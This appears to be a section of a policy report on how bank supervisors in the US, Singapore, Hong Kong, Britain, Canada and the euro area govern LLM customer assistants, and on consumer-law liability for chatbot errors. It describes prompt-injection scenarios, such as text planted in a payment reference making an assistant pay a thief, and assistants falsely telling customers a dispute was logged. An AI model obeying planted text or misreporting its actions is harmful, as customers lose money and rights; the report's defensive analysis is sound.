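The most detailed federal document on the subject is OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the OCC gave its examiners on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. "Super intelligence" (SI) has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since autumn 2026. The term includes ordinary bank chatbots and does not imply abilities beyond those of humans.

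The OCC framework has 16 components and explicitly covers customer service and payments. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than the April guidance, which deals with other models. The OCC drafted the framework with the help of AI, after which people reviewed and approved the text, and it plans to update the framework regularly.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider, so any bank with an assistant would be wise to read it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the components, and nearly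 every one of its suggestions is about what a bank "may" or "could" do.

The first component is permitted use. Before launch, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the assistant is for, what it is not for, who or what may use it, which data and systems it can reach, and what actions it can take. Users may include AI agents that customers send to talk to the assistant. The bank may also specify when a person must review the assistant's work or suspend the assistant. The list of excluded uses is especially useful for testing against attacks, because testers need to know what counts as a failure. For example, if the document rules out adding new payees, the assistant fails the test if a tester gets it to add one.

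The framework distinguishes between a person who approves an output or action before it takes effect ("human-in-the-loop") and a person who watches the system and can step in ("human-on-the-loop"). No bank could have employees approve every answer about opening hours, so an information assistant will normally have at most the second kind of review. An employee could approve unusual payments before they leave the bank, but many payments assistants will instead ask the customer to tap "confirm". This check is weaker than it looks. In the attack that Blue41 demonstrated, the assistant itself showed the customer a fraudulent request, and a customer who trusts the bank's app may approve it. An employee watching the system offers little protection for instant payments unless they can stop one within seconds.

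Under the monitoring component, a bank may track both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Many chatbot dashboards show only averages, such as the share of customers who rate a reply as helpful. A prompt injection that works on 20 customers out of a million would not visibly change that figure. To catch it, the bank would need alerts for specific events, such as a reply that links outside the bank's own site.

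Examiners may also look at whether the bank treats an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of its "attack surface", meaning all the places an attacker could try to get in. This consideration comes from the cybersecurity component and applies well to prompt injection. Removing a tool the assistant seldom needs can improve security more than giving it more instructions.

For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, recover, and compensate customers. These tests, which include checking that the kill switch works, are separate from tests of whether anyone can trick the assistant.

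How much a bank tests, and how rigorously, often and independently, may depend on how material the use is. Examiners therefore have reason to expect more tests of a payments assistant than of an information assistant. The framework has no enforceable standards, so it does not oblige a bank to run a red-team test on either. Examiners still have good grounds to ask about attacks, because the framework's overarching principle links the strength of controls to the consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse", and misuse presumably includes deliberate attempts to make it fail.

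The framework also revives some of what the agencies had set aside in April. According to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, as long as the bank adapts them to variable output and to models that suppliers update continuously. The OCC thus kept the useful parts of the older approach as a reference for examiners, without making them an expectation for banks.

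### Sorting the three assistants by consequence

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may base the classification on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much the bank lets the software decide and do. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

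More specific factors include whether the bank can reverse a mistake, how sensitive the data is and what the system has permission to do. The table applies these factors to the three example assistants, and the placements in the last row are judgements based on them.

| Factor | Information assistant | Account assistant | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure or misuse | False statements about products | Exposure of a customer's records, or poor guidance based on them | Theft or misdirected payments |
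| Reversibility | Usually good, because the bank can correct the statement and compensate people | Poor for disclosed data | Poor for instant payments |
| Permissions | Reply only | Read account records | Move money and change settings |
| Data sensitivity | Low, apart from what people type | High | High |
| Likely placement | Low | Middle | High |

An assistant's details could change its tier. A payments assistant that can only move money between a customer's own accounts is much less attractive to thieves, so a middle tier might be enough. An information assistant may need a higher tier if it explains early repayment charges to hundreds of thousands of mortgage customers, because one wrong sentence could cost many of them money.

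The EU's AI Act doesn't account for the risk of moving money, so a bank that operates in both the EU and the United States can't substitute its AI Act category for this kind of assessment.

### The state examiners' playbook

Most American banks have a state charter, so the OCC's framework does not guide their examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That share is by number of banks, not assets, and the very largest banks are mostly national banks supervised by the OCC. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

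The playbook includes generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) noted, whereas the federal agencies left it out of their April guidance. The playbook is also relevant to financial technology companies, some of which offer customers much the same assistants as banks do. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described state regulators as beginning to define AI oversight inside these companies too.

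By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms clearer expectations for documenting how they use it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). This is in tension with the federal effort to steer examiners away from documentation concerns. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, so a state examiner might ask for full documentation of its assistant while an FDIC examiner asks about it only if it could cause a material loss. The bank would do best to prepare the full documentation, because it will need much of the same information to show the FDIC how large a loss the assistant could cause.

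## Governance and validation rules in Singapore, Hong Kong, Britain, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors in other financial centres have mostly kept LLMs within their general rules for AI or for models, whereas the American agencies have excluded them. Singapore has gone furthest, with guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. But those guidelines apply only from October 2027, and Canada's new ones from May 2027, so a bank launching an assistant in either country in December 2026 still works under older documents.

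### Singapore's guidelines

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they cover every financial institution that MAS supervises and every kind of AI, expressly including generative systems and agents. They therefore apply to assistants that only explain fees as well as to payments assistants.

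Unlike its notices, MAS's guidelines do not bind banks, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when judging how risky the bank is. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that each institution should assess how best to meet the guidelines' expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use.

Banks can phase the guidelines in over two years.

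| Section | Subject | Date | What it means for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight by the board and senior management | 7 October 2027 | Named people answer for it, and the board has decided how much risk it may carry |
| 4 | Systems, policies and procedures for managing AI risk | 7 October 2027 | The bank has listed it and rated its risk |
| 5 | Controls over the AI life cycle | 7 October 2028 | The bank tests it, monitors it and controls changes to it |
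| 6 | Capability and capacity | 7 October 2028 | The bank has the staff and technology to do all this |

Tan lists "risk appetite" among the matters boards and senior managers should settle. For an assistant, they could decide that it may never add a new payee, or that the bank will honour the assistant's mistaken promises up to a certain sum. Such decisions also give testers specific criteria.

MAS's November 2025 draft asked institutions to rate the risk of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. A payments assistant would rate high on all three. An information assistant would rate lower on impact, but an LLM is complex whatever its job. The OCC's illustrative tiers give little weight to technical sophistication, so the two methods could give different ratings to a simple rule-based agent that can start transfers. A bank using MAS's factors would have to make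 sure that a low complexity score did not lead it to overlook the agent's possible impact.

The life cycle controls in the draft included data management, human oversight, evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) also covers the draft's cybersecurity provisions. Change management matters especially for an assistant because tests of an earlier LLM are weak evidence about how its replacement will perform.

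MAS's expectations on controls take effect a year after those on oversight. If a bank launches a payments assistant in early 2028, MAS will expect it to have listed the assistant and rated its risk, while the new expectations on testing will still be months away. Few banks would launch such a product untested, but a supervisor who wants to see the test results before then will have to rely on MAS's existing rules on technology risk.

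### What changed from the draft, and what it says about attacks

The most obvious change in the final version is a second transition year for Sections 5 and 6. The draft offered a single 12-month transition period, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). The structure seems unchanged, since the four areas that Rahmat Lim & Partners listed in the draft (oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capabilities and capacity) are the same ones that now have start dates.

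Third-party AI is more prominent in the final guidelines than in the draft, where it was one item in the list of life cycle controls. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists it as one of the four key expectations, alongside clear accountability, managing risk across the life cycle, and proportionality. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or operates it. A bank that rents a finished chatbot is therefore still responsible for the chatbot's answers.

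The industry offered little opposition. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms and banks in Asia, told MAS in January that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability. According to Tan, respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. This is unsurprising, since general principles leave most detailed decisions to the banks.

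The four key expectations do not include adversarial testing, but MAS clearly had attacks in mind. Hogan Lovells lists security vulnerabilities among the growing risks that led MAS to write the guidelines, along with hallucinations (confident statements that are false) and infringements of personal data. Techgoondu noted that the consultation paper also listed prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from or relies on). A bank that tested its assistant only with ordinary questions would struggle to explain to MAS why it had left out a risk that MAS had named. However, naming a risk does not require a particular test, so the bank still chooses how many attacks to try, who tries them and what rate of successful attacks it will tolerate.

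### What banks in Singapore do in practice

MAS based much of its thinking on a review of selected banks, which it published as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper sets out good practices for governing AI, identifying and rating it, and developing, validating and monitoring it, with separate chapters on generative AI and third-party AI. The review covered only banks, but MAS said other financial institutions should also take note of the practices.

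At the time, the banks mostly kept generative AI away from customers. They used it to help employees, for example by summarising documents, and had a person check the results. They tested LLMs on the tasks they planned to use them for, rather than relying on general benchmark scores. They also filtered inputs and outputs for toxic or biased text and leaks of private data, and limited the LLMs' access to sensitive information. Where a supplier would not reveal how its model worked, some banks ran extra tests to compensate.

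Most of these practices also apply to an assistant, but having an employee check every answer does not. By 2026, Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC had launched customer chatbots or were about to. The 2024 paper is therefore better evidence of how banks govern internal tools than of how they protect an assistant that strangers can attack.

The more recent guide is a toolkit from Project MindForge, an industry consortium that works with MAS. According to Digital Policy Alert, 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others developed it, and it was published on 20 March 2026. The toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* describes its main part, an "operationalisation handbook" with detailed guidance on putting a risk framework into practice, and a supplement of case studies on what institutions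 learned. There is also a shorter handbook for executives, intended for institutions with different levels of AI experience, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

The toolkit is the obvious place for a smaller bank to start, and MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has presented it as a way to apply the guidelines, according to Fintech News Singapore. But the consortium wrote it while MAS was still reviewing responses to the draft guidelines, as Rajah & Tann Asia pointed out, so a bank should check the templates against the October text. The institutions also wrote their own case studies. These show how a bank organised its reviews, but they may leave out attacks that succeeded, because banks have little reason to publish them.

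### Agents in Singapore

MAS has published less that a bank can apply directly to agents. The guidelines cover them, but Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what more guidance on agentic AI would be useful.

The most specific document so far is an industry white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS published it with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). "At runtime" means the safeguards operate while the agent is working, unlike a review before launch. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight applies, and what it records about consequential decisions.

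If a customer asks a payments assistant to send S$6,000 to a builder they have never paid before, a bank using a scheme like SAFR's would already have decided whether the assistant may pay new payees. It might also have set a sum above which an employee must review the payment. Afterwards, a record would show what the customer asked for and who authorised the payment. If the request came from an instruction planted in a PDF, the authorisation rule might stop it, and the record would at least help the bank find out what happened.

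SAFR is a non-binding industry proposal, but MAS seems to be prioritising the subject. On 18 November 2026, in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) announced three national AI missions for financial services, including one on safe agentic transactions.

### Hong Kong's sandbox

The HKMA has relied on broad principles and supervised trials. In November 2019 it sent banks high-level principles on AI, which make the board and senior management accountable for AI and say that banks should validate it, keep auditable records, oversee suppliers, maintain cybersecurity and have a fallback plan. This guidance remains in effect and is broad enough to cover an LLM assistant, although it predates ChatGPT by three years. It does not include red-team tests. A 2024 circular separately covers customer protection when banks use generative AI.

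In August 2024, the HKMA and Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, announced a generative AI sandbox. Banks can use it to test systems in a controlled setting, with technical help and early feedback from the supervisor. The first group, chosen from more than 40 proposals, had 10 banks and 15 uses in risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. A second group, announced in October 2025, had 20 banks and 27 uses.

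The early trials found that LLMs could save staff a good deal of time on work such as drafting and summarising, but banks had to build controls around the models to get reliable answers. Connecting an LLM to approved documents made it less likely to invent facts, though it still sometimes did. Banks also used a second model to check the first one's answers and kept people involved in important work.

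The second group put more emphasis on safety. Some of its banks aimed to automate quality checks on LLM output and make customer chatbots more accurate and consistent. Others planned to use simulated attacks to improve their defences against deepfakes (faked voices or video). This adversarial testing may cover whether a fake face gets through an identity check, but it does not test whether a chatbot will obey an instruction planted in a payment reference.

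Participation in the HKMA's sandbox is voluntary, and a successful trial does not mean the HKMA has approved the product. The trials are probably most useful to supervisors, who can observe LLM failures before customers encounter them. Banks outside the sandbox get only the published lessons, which cover accuracy more than attacks.

### Britain's model rules and senior managers

The PRA sets out its expectations on models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, whereas the American guidance of April 2026 refers to numerical estimates. An LLM that reads a complaint and writes a reply therefore fits the British definition much more easily. The PRA also suggests that banks consider applying relevant parts of the statement to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even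 if those methods are not models.

SS1/23 has five principles. For an assistant they would work out roughly as follows:

- The bank lists the assistant as a model and puts it in a tier according to its materiality and complexity.
- The board approves the overall framework, and a named senior manager is responsible for it.
- Developers document the assistant's purpose, data, tests and known limitations.
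- People independent of the developers validate it and keep checking its performance.
- Where weaknesses remain, the bank limits how it uses the assistant, for example by taking away the payment tool.

The statement does not mention prompt injection or require adversarial testing. The PRA wrote it mainly with predictive models in mind, so it has the same difficulty as SR 11-7. A validator could reasonably include attacks when testing an assistant's limitations, but omitting them would not clearly depart from the text.

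SS1/23 applies only to banks that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These are mostly large, established banks. A newer bank without that permission could launch a payments assistant that SS1/23 would not cover, although the PRA's general rules on governance and risk control would still apply.

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regime has no role specifically for AI, so responsibility for an assistant may fall to the head of operations, the head of risk or the person running the retail business.

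This may do more to encourage testing than SS1/23 does. A manager who approved a payments assistant without asking whether anyone had tried to trick it would find it hard to argue, after a theft, that the decision was reasonable. It is less clear how much testing is enough, because the manager can't explain why the LLM wrote a particular sentence and no regulator has said what attack success rate a reasonable person would accept.

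### The FCA's decision not to write AI rules

The FCA has said it does not plan to introduce extra rules for AI. It relies on the senior managers regime and on existing conduct rules such as the Consumer Duty, and it argues that detailed AI rules would soon be out of date. This argument has some merit, since a chatbot rule written in 2023 would hardly have covered assistants that read uploaded PDFs and arrange payments.

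The FCA offers help to individual firms instead of new rules. Its AI Live Testing scheme is for firms ready to use an AI system with real customers in Britain. The first group, which joined in late 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Firms discuss with the FCA how to test the system and how to monitor it once it is live. Advai, a British AI-testing company, provides technical support. The scheme does not suspend any rules, and a firm remains responsible for whatever its system does. Because the scheme is voluntary and small, it can't show the FCA every assistant on the market.

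In a January 2026 report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and to explain more clearly who inside a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. It also called for AI-specific stress tests, which would examine how firms cope with a market shock set off by AI rather than how chatbots respond to customers.

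The FCA has kept to its position. Its main response so far is a collection of examples of good and poor practice, which it published in October 2026, within the committee's deadline. The examples help compliance officers understand what the FCA regards as careless, but they create no new duty. The committee's criticism is therefore still partly valid for attacks, where firms have few settled standards of their own.

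### Canada's Guideline E-23

OSFI published its final revised Guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, a shorter version from 2017 applies to banks. The new version covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

OSFI's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. It refers to processing input data to generate "results", which need not be numbers, so an LLM assistant easily qualifies. Like MAS's guidelines, OSFI's are expectations rather than law, but OSFI can raise a bank's risk rating or step up supervision if the bank ignores them.

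Under E-23, an institution should keep an inventory of its models and give each one a risk rating, which determines how closely the institution reviews and monitors it. The rating can reflect a model's complexity or autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. Autonomy is a useful factor for assistants because it distinguishes one that suggests a transfer from one that makes it. The guideline covers all models, including those from suppliers, from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement.

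OSFI does not require red-team tests in E-23. The closest requirement is the review stage, when people independent of the developers assess whether the model works as intended and what its limits are. As with SS1/23, a careful reviewer would count a chatbot's ignoring its instructions when a user insists as a limit, but the bank decides whether to do so. Canadian banks have until May 2027 to decide which of their chatbots count as models and to rate them. For a large bank with dozens of small LLM tools, finding them all may be the slowest part.

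### The euro area

The ECB has no general guide to LLMs. Its most detailed expectations on machine learning are in its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, and concern the models banks use to calculate capital. Among other things, the ECB expects a bank to be able to explain a model's results and justify its complexity. These expectations do not apply to a customer assistant, because it does not calculate capital.

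In its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028, the ECB said it would take a more targeted approach to banks' use of AI, with a focus on generative applications. Supervisors can ask a bank about its assistant as part of that work. The priorities indicate what supervisors are likely to ask about, but do not set a standard for banks' answers.

The EBA compared the AI Act with existing EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit assessment, and reported in November 2025 that it found no significant contradictions. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines and planned to spend 2026 and 2027 helping supervisors apply the two sets of law consistently. An assistant that takes no part in lending therefore faces very few AI-specific requirements beyond the duties to tell users they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content.

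The binding law is more general. EU banking law requires sound governance and internal controls, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets detailed duties on technology risk, including supplier risk. A euro-area bank therefore faces more binding rules on the security of its assistant than a bank in Singapore, but has less guidance on how to validate the LLM.

### Compared with the American exclusion

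With LLMs included in a general framework, a supervisor in Singapore or Canada will be able to ask for the assistant's inventory entry, risk rating and independent review without first establishing that a chatbot is a model. American banks can still dispute that point. Many of them keep all of these records, but the April guidance gives examiners no basis for expecting them.

Including LLMs in a framework doesn't, however, produce a good way to test them. A framework that covers everything from credit scores to chatbots has to be general, and a bank could satisfy much of it by showing that its assistant answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly. The OCC's November framework gives examiners more specific questions about attacks than SS1/23 or E-23 does, because it refers to misuse and treats an agent's tools as part of the attack surface, but it sets no expectations for banks.

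It would probably be better to combine a general duty to list, rate and review every assistant with separate guidance on testing LLMs that supervisors can update every year or so. Singapore is closest to this, if its 2027 consultation leads to specific guidance on agents. Meanwhile, a bank that operates in several of these places can keep one inventory for all of them, which should still include its American assistants.

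| Place | Main document | Binding? | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it cover an LLM assistant? | Does it call for adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS AI risk management guidelines | No, but MAS can weigh compliance | Issued; apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | Yes, including agents | Not among the key expectations; the 2025 consultation named prompt injection as a risk |
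| Hong Kong | HKMA high-level principles on AI | No | In effect since 2019 | Yes, in general terms | No; some sandbox trials simulate deepfake attacks |
| Britain | PRA statement SS1/23 | No, but senior managers are personally accountable under binding rules | In effect since May 2024 | Probably, at banks with approved capital models | No |
| Canada | OSFI Guideline E-23 | No, but OSFI can act on shortcomings | Final; applies from May 2027 | Yes, through its definition of a model | No |
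| Euro area | No general AI guide from the ECB or EBA | General governance law and DORA bind | In effect | Only through general duties | Not for LLMs specifically |
| United States | Model risk guidance of April 2026 | No | In effect | No, it excludes generative and agentic AI | No |
| United States | OCC framework for examiners | No, and it sets no expectations for banks | In use since November 2026 | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises | No, but examiners may ask about misuse |

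## Consumer protection when an assistant misleads or obstructs a customer

The governance frameworks mostly let a bank decide how accurate its assistant should be. Consumer protection law addresses what happens to the customer, and most of the American rules already apply to banks regardless of the software they use.

### One wrong answer about an overdraft fee

The UDAAP ban has separate tests for unfair, deceptive and abusive conduct, and conduct that meets any one of them is illegal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines "unfair" and "abusive", while the test for deception comes from regulators' policy and court decisions.

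Suppose a customer with $40 in a checking account asks, "If my $55 gas bill goes out tomorrow, will you charge me?" The assistant replies, "No, we waive the overdraft fee if you're less than $25 overdrawn." In fact, the bank waives the fee only for overdrafts of up to $5. The customer has $300 in savings but doesn't move any of it. The bank pays the bill and charges a $35 fee.

A chatbot's reply is deceptive if it is likely to mislead the customer, the customer's interpretation is reasonable, and the reply is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. A reply that plainly states a false figure for the cost of an account seems to meet all three conditions, since a customer can reasonably take it at face value and use it to choose an account. The regulator does not have to prove that the bank meant to mislead anyone. A warning under the chat window that AI can make mistakes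 probably wouldn't help the bank much, since it doesn't correct the false figure.

Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A $35 fee is small, but regulators can add up small losses, and 4,000 such fees would total $140,000. The customer was trying to avoid the fee by asking about it, so the bank would have a weak argument that the correct fee schedule was one click away. Quick answers at any hour are a benefit, but the bank could keep that benefit and prevent most of the harm by having ordinary software insert the fee from the official schedule.

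A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term of the product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. A false statement about a fee arguably interferes with understanding, but a bank that refunds the $35 as soon as it learns of the mistake has hardly taken unreasonable advantage of the customer. A bank that finds the error in its chat logs and keeps the fees is much more exposed to a claim of abusive conduct.

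It is less clear how many wrong answers a regulator would need to bring a case. The statute covers an "act" as well as a "practice", so in principle one reply could be enough. But agencies usually pursue patterns, and an LLM may give the wrong answer in only one conversation in 500. A regulator would probably look at how many customers lost money, what the bank's tests had shown and how quickly it fixed the problem.

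### Conversations that start a legal deadline

Some messages create specific duties for the bank, even if the assistant doesn't recognise them. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts, has the tightest deadlines. Customers can report an error orally or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out what the bank must then do:

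- Start investigating promptly, without waiting for a police report or a signed statement.
- Finish within 10 business days, or 20 if the account is new.
- If it needs longer, credit the customer's account provisionally. It then has 45 calendar days in most cases and 90 in some, such as disputes over debit card purchases in shops.
- Correct an error within one business day of finding it, and report the result within three business days of finishing.

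If a customer types "I never sent $400 to this person" on a Monday, the deadline normally runs from that day, even if the assistant replies with general advice about scams and no employee reads the chat. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* makes an exception for a bank that accepts notices only at a phone number or address it has disclosed, as long as it has reasonable procedures for referring customers there. A bank could lose this exception if its assistant keeps redirecting customers without sending them to that number or address.

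The assistant also has to distinguish error reports from similar messages. "Has my rent gone out?" does not count as reporting an error. A request for information about a transfer generally does, unless the customer clearly wants a copy for tax or other records. The bank's duties end if the customer voluntarily withdraws the report. An assistant that suggests the payment was probably a forgotten subscription may be helping the customer or talking them out of a valid claim. The customer may not know that they can raise the matter again within the original 60 days.

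Banks had trouble with these rules before they used LLMs. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, notes that examiners continue to find violations of Regulation E's error procedures. An examiner could therefore ask for a sample of chats in which customers disputed a transfer and check what the bank did next, without asking about AI.

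Regulation Z, which covers credit cards among other loans, is stricter about how customers report a billing error. The notice must be in writing and reach the bank's disclosed address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. Under CFPB text on the rule, an electronic notice counts as written if the customer sends it in the way the bank has specified. A chat message counts if the bank has named the chat as a channel for billing disputes, but may not otherwise. The bank must acknowledge a valid notice within 30 days unless it has already resolved the dispute, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). If an assistant says "I've logged your dispute" when the chat is not an accepted channel, the customer could miss the deadline, and the false reassurance could be deceptive.

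Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. A statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

An assistant can trigger this duty before the customer fills in a form. Under the official commentary, a lender treats an inquiry as an application if it evaluates information about the consumer, decides to decline and says so. Suppose a customer asks, "Could I get a $5,000 loan?" An assistant that lists the general requirements has only answered a question, but if it looks at the customer's account and replies, "Sorry, you wouldn't qualify," the bank may have refused an application. The customer would have no way of knowing whether that reply was the bank's decision or,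 as the bank might argue, only an LLM's guess.

The reasons a bank gives must also be the actual reasons for the refusal. If a scoring model rejected the customer because of high card balances, an LLM might still give a plausible but false reason, such as a short credit history. A bank can avoid this by having the assistant repeat the reasons the lending system recorded, or by not letting it explain refusals.

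### Who pays when a manipulated assistant moves money

Regulation E limits what a customer can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines this as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. The drafters were thinking of thieves with stolen cards, so some answers below are judgements about how the rule would apply to an assistant.

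| What happened | Is the transfer unauthorized? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a stolen password and tells the bank's assistant to pay | Yes | The bank, apart from a limited amount that depends on how soon the customer reports it |
| Text planted in a payment reference makes the bank's assistant pay a thief | Probably | The bank |
| Planted text makes the assistant show a false request, and the customer taps "confirm" | Disputed | Often the customer |
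| The bank's assistant pays the wrong Sam by mistake | Probably not, but it is an incorrect transfer | The bank |
| The customer's own outside agent goes beyond its instructions | Probably not | The customer |
| A thief takes control of the customer's outside agent | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the planted-text case, the customer asked an innocent question and never requested a payment. The thief caused the transfer without authority, so it fits the definition of "unauthorized" reasonably well. The definition excludes transfers initiated by the financial institution, but the bank would gain little by arguing that its own software initiated the payment, because Regulation E also treats an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must correct. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* adds that customers are not liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a bank's employee, and it would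 be odd to treat them worse because the bank used software instead.

The bank has a better argument if the customer gave access to someone who then abused it. Under the same commentary, a customer who gives a card or password to a family member is fully liable when that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Switching on the bank's own assistant is different from giving a password to an outsider, because the bank built the assistant and decides what text it reads.

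Benton explains that the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. A log showing that the customer was logged in would not prove this if the assistant had just read a stranger's payment reference. The bank would need to show what the customer typed, what else the assistant read and what made it call the payment tool. The customer's carelessness does not increase their liability under Regulation E.

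When a customer is tricked, their protection can depend on whether they confirmed the payment themselves. According to *Regulation E*, by Bankers Compliance, a training company for banks, a customer who enters the details and presses "send" has authorized the payment, even if someone tricked them. If planted text persuades the customer to reveal a password, and the thief uses it to make the transfer, the transfer is unauthorized. Two customers could therefore fall for the same false message in the bank's app, and only the one who gave away a password would have clear protection. The other might still argue that the screen hid what they were approving, or that the bank's conduct was unfair. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse many victims of such tricks since October 2024, up to £85,000 a claim.

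Outside agents are a separate problem, because the customer chooses the agent and gives it access. Wells Fargo added terms covering these agents on 24 November 2026. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the bank as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several of the largest American banks have tightened their terms while building their own assistants.

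These terms may have less effect than they seem to. If an agent exceeds the customer's instructions, the customer would probably be liable even without them. If a thief takes control of the agent, the terms treat the transfer as authorized, though it might be unauthorized under Regulation E. Customers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so in that case the contract would not determine who pays. A court would have to decide whether the thief obtained access by fraud or the customer granted it.

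Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, called the legal protections "murky" in October, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expected AI agents to test the limits of consumer law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents.

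### What the CFPB found in 2023

The CFPB published its chatbot report in June 2023, when the ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots. Besides the "doom loops", the CFPB found that a chatbot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words. People with limited English were especially likely to have this problem. Some chatbots answered a dispute by repeating the account information the customer was disputing.

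The bureau also saw a commercial reason for poor service. It cited an estimate that chatbots saved about $0.70 per conversation compared with employees, and suggested that automated systems might be less likely to waive fees. It warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognize that a customer was invoking a federal right.

The report relied heavily on complaints, so it shows how chatbots fail but not how often. Many of those chatbots were also rule-based. An LLM is much more likely to recognize "someone's been in my account" as a report of fraud. But it can also tell the customer that it has opened a dispute when it hasn't, which is arguably worse than missing the report, because the customer stops trying.

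### A smaller bureau and a larger role for the states

The CFPB has become much less active since then. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices. The statutory definition of "abusive" has not changed, but banks lost the bureau's most detailed explanation of it.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures.

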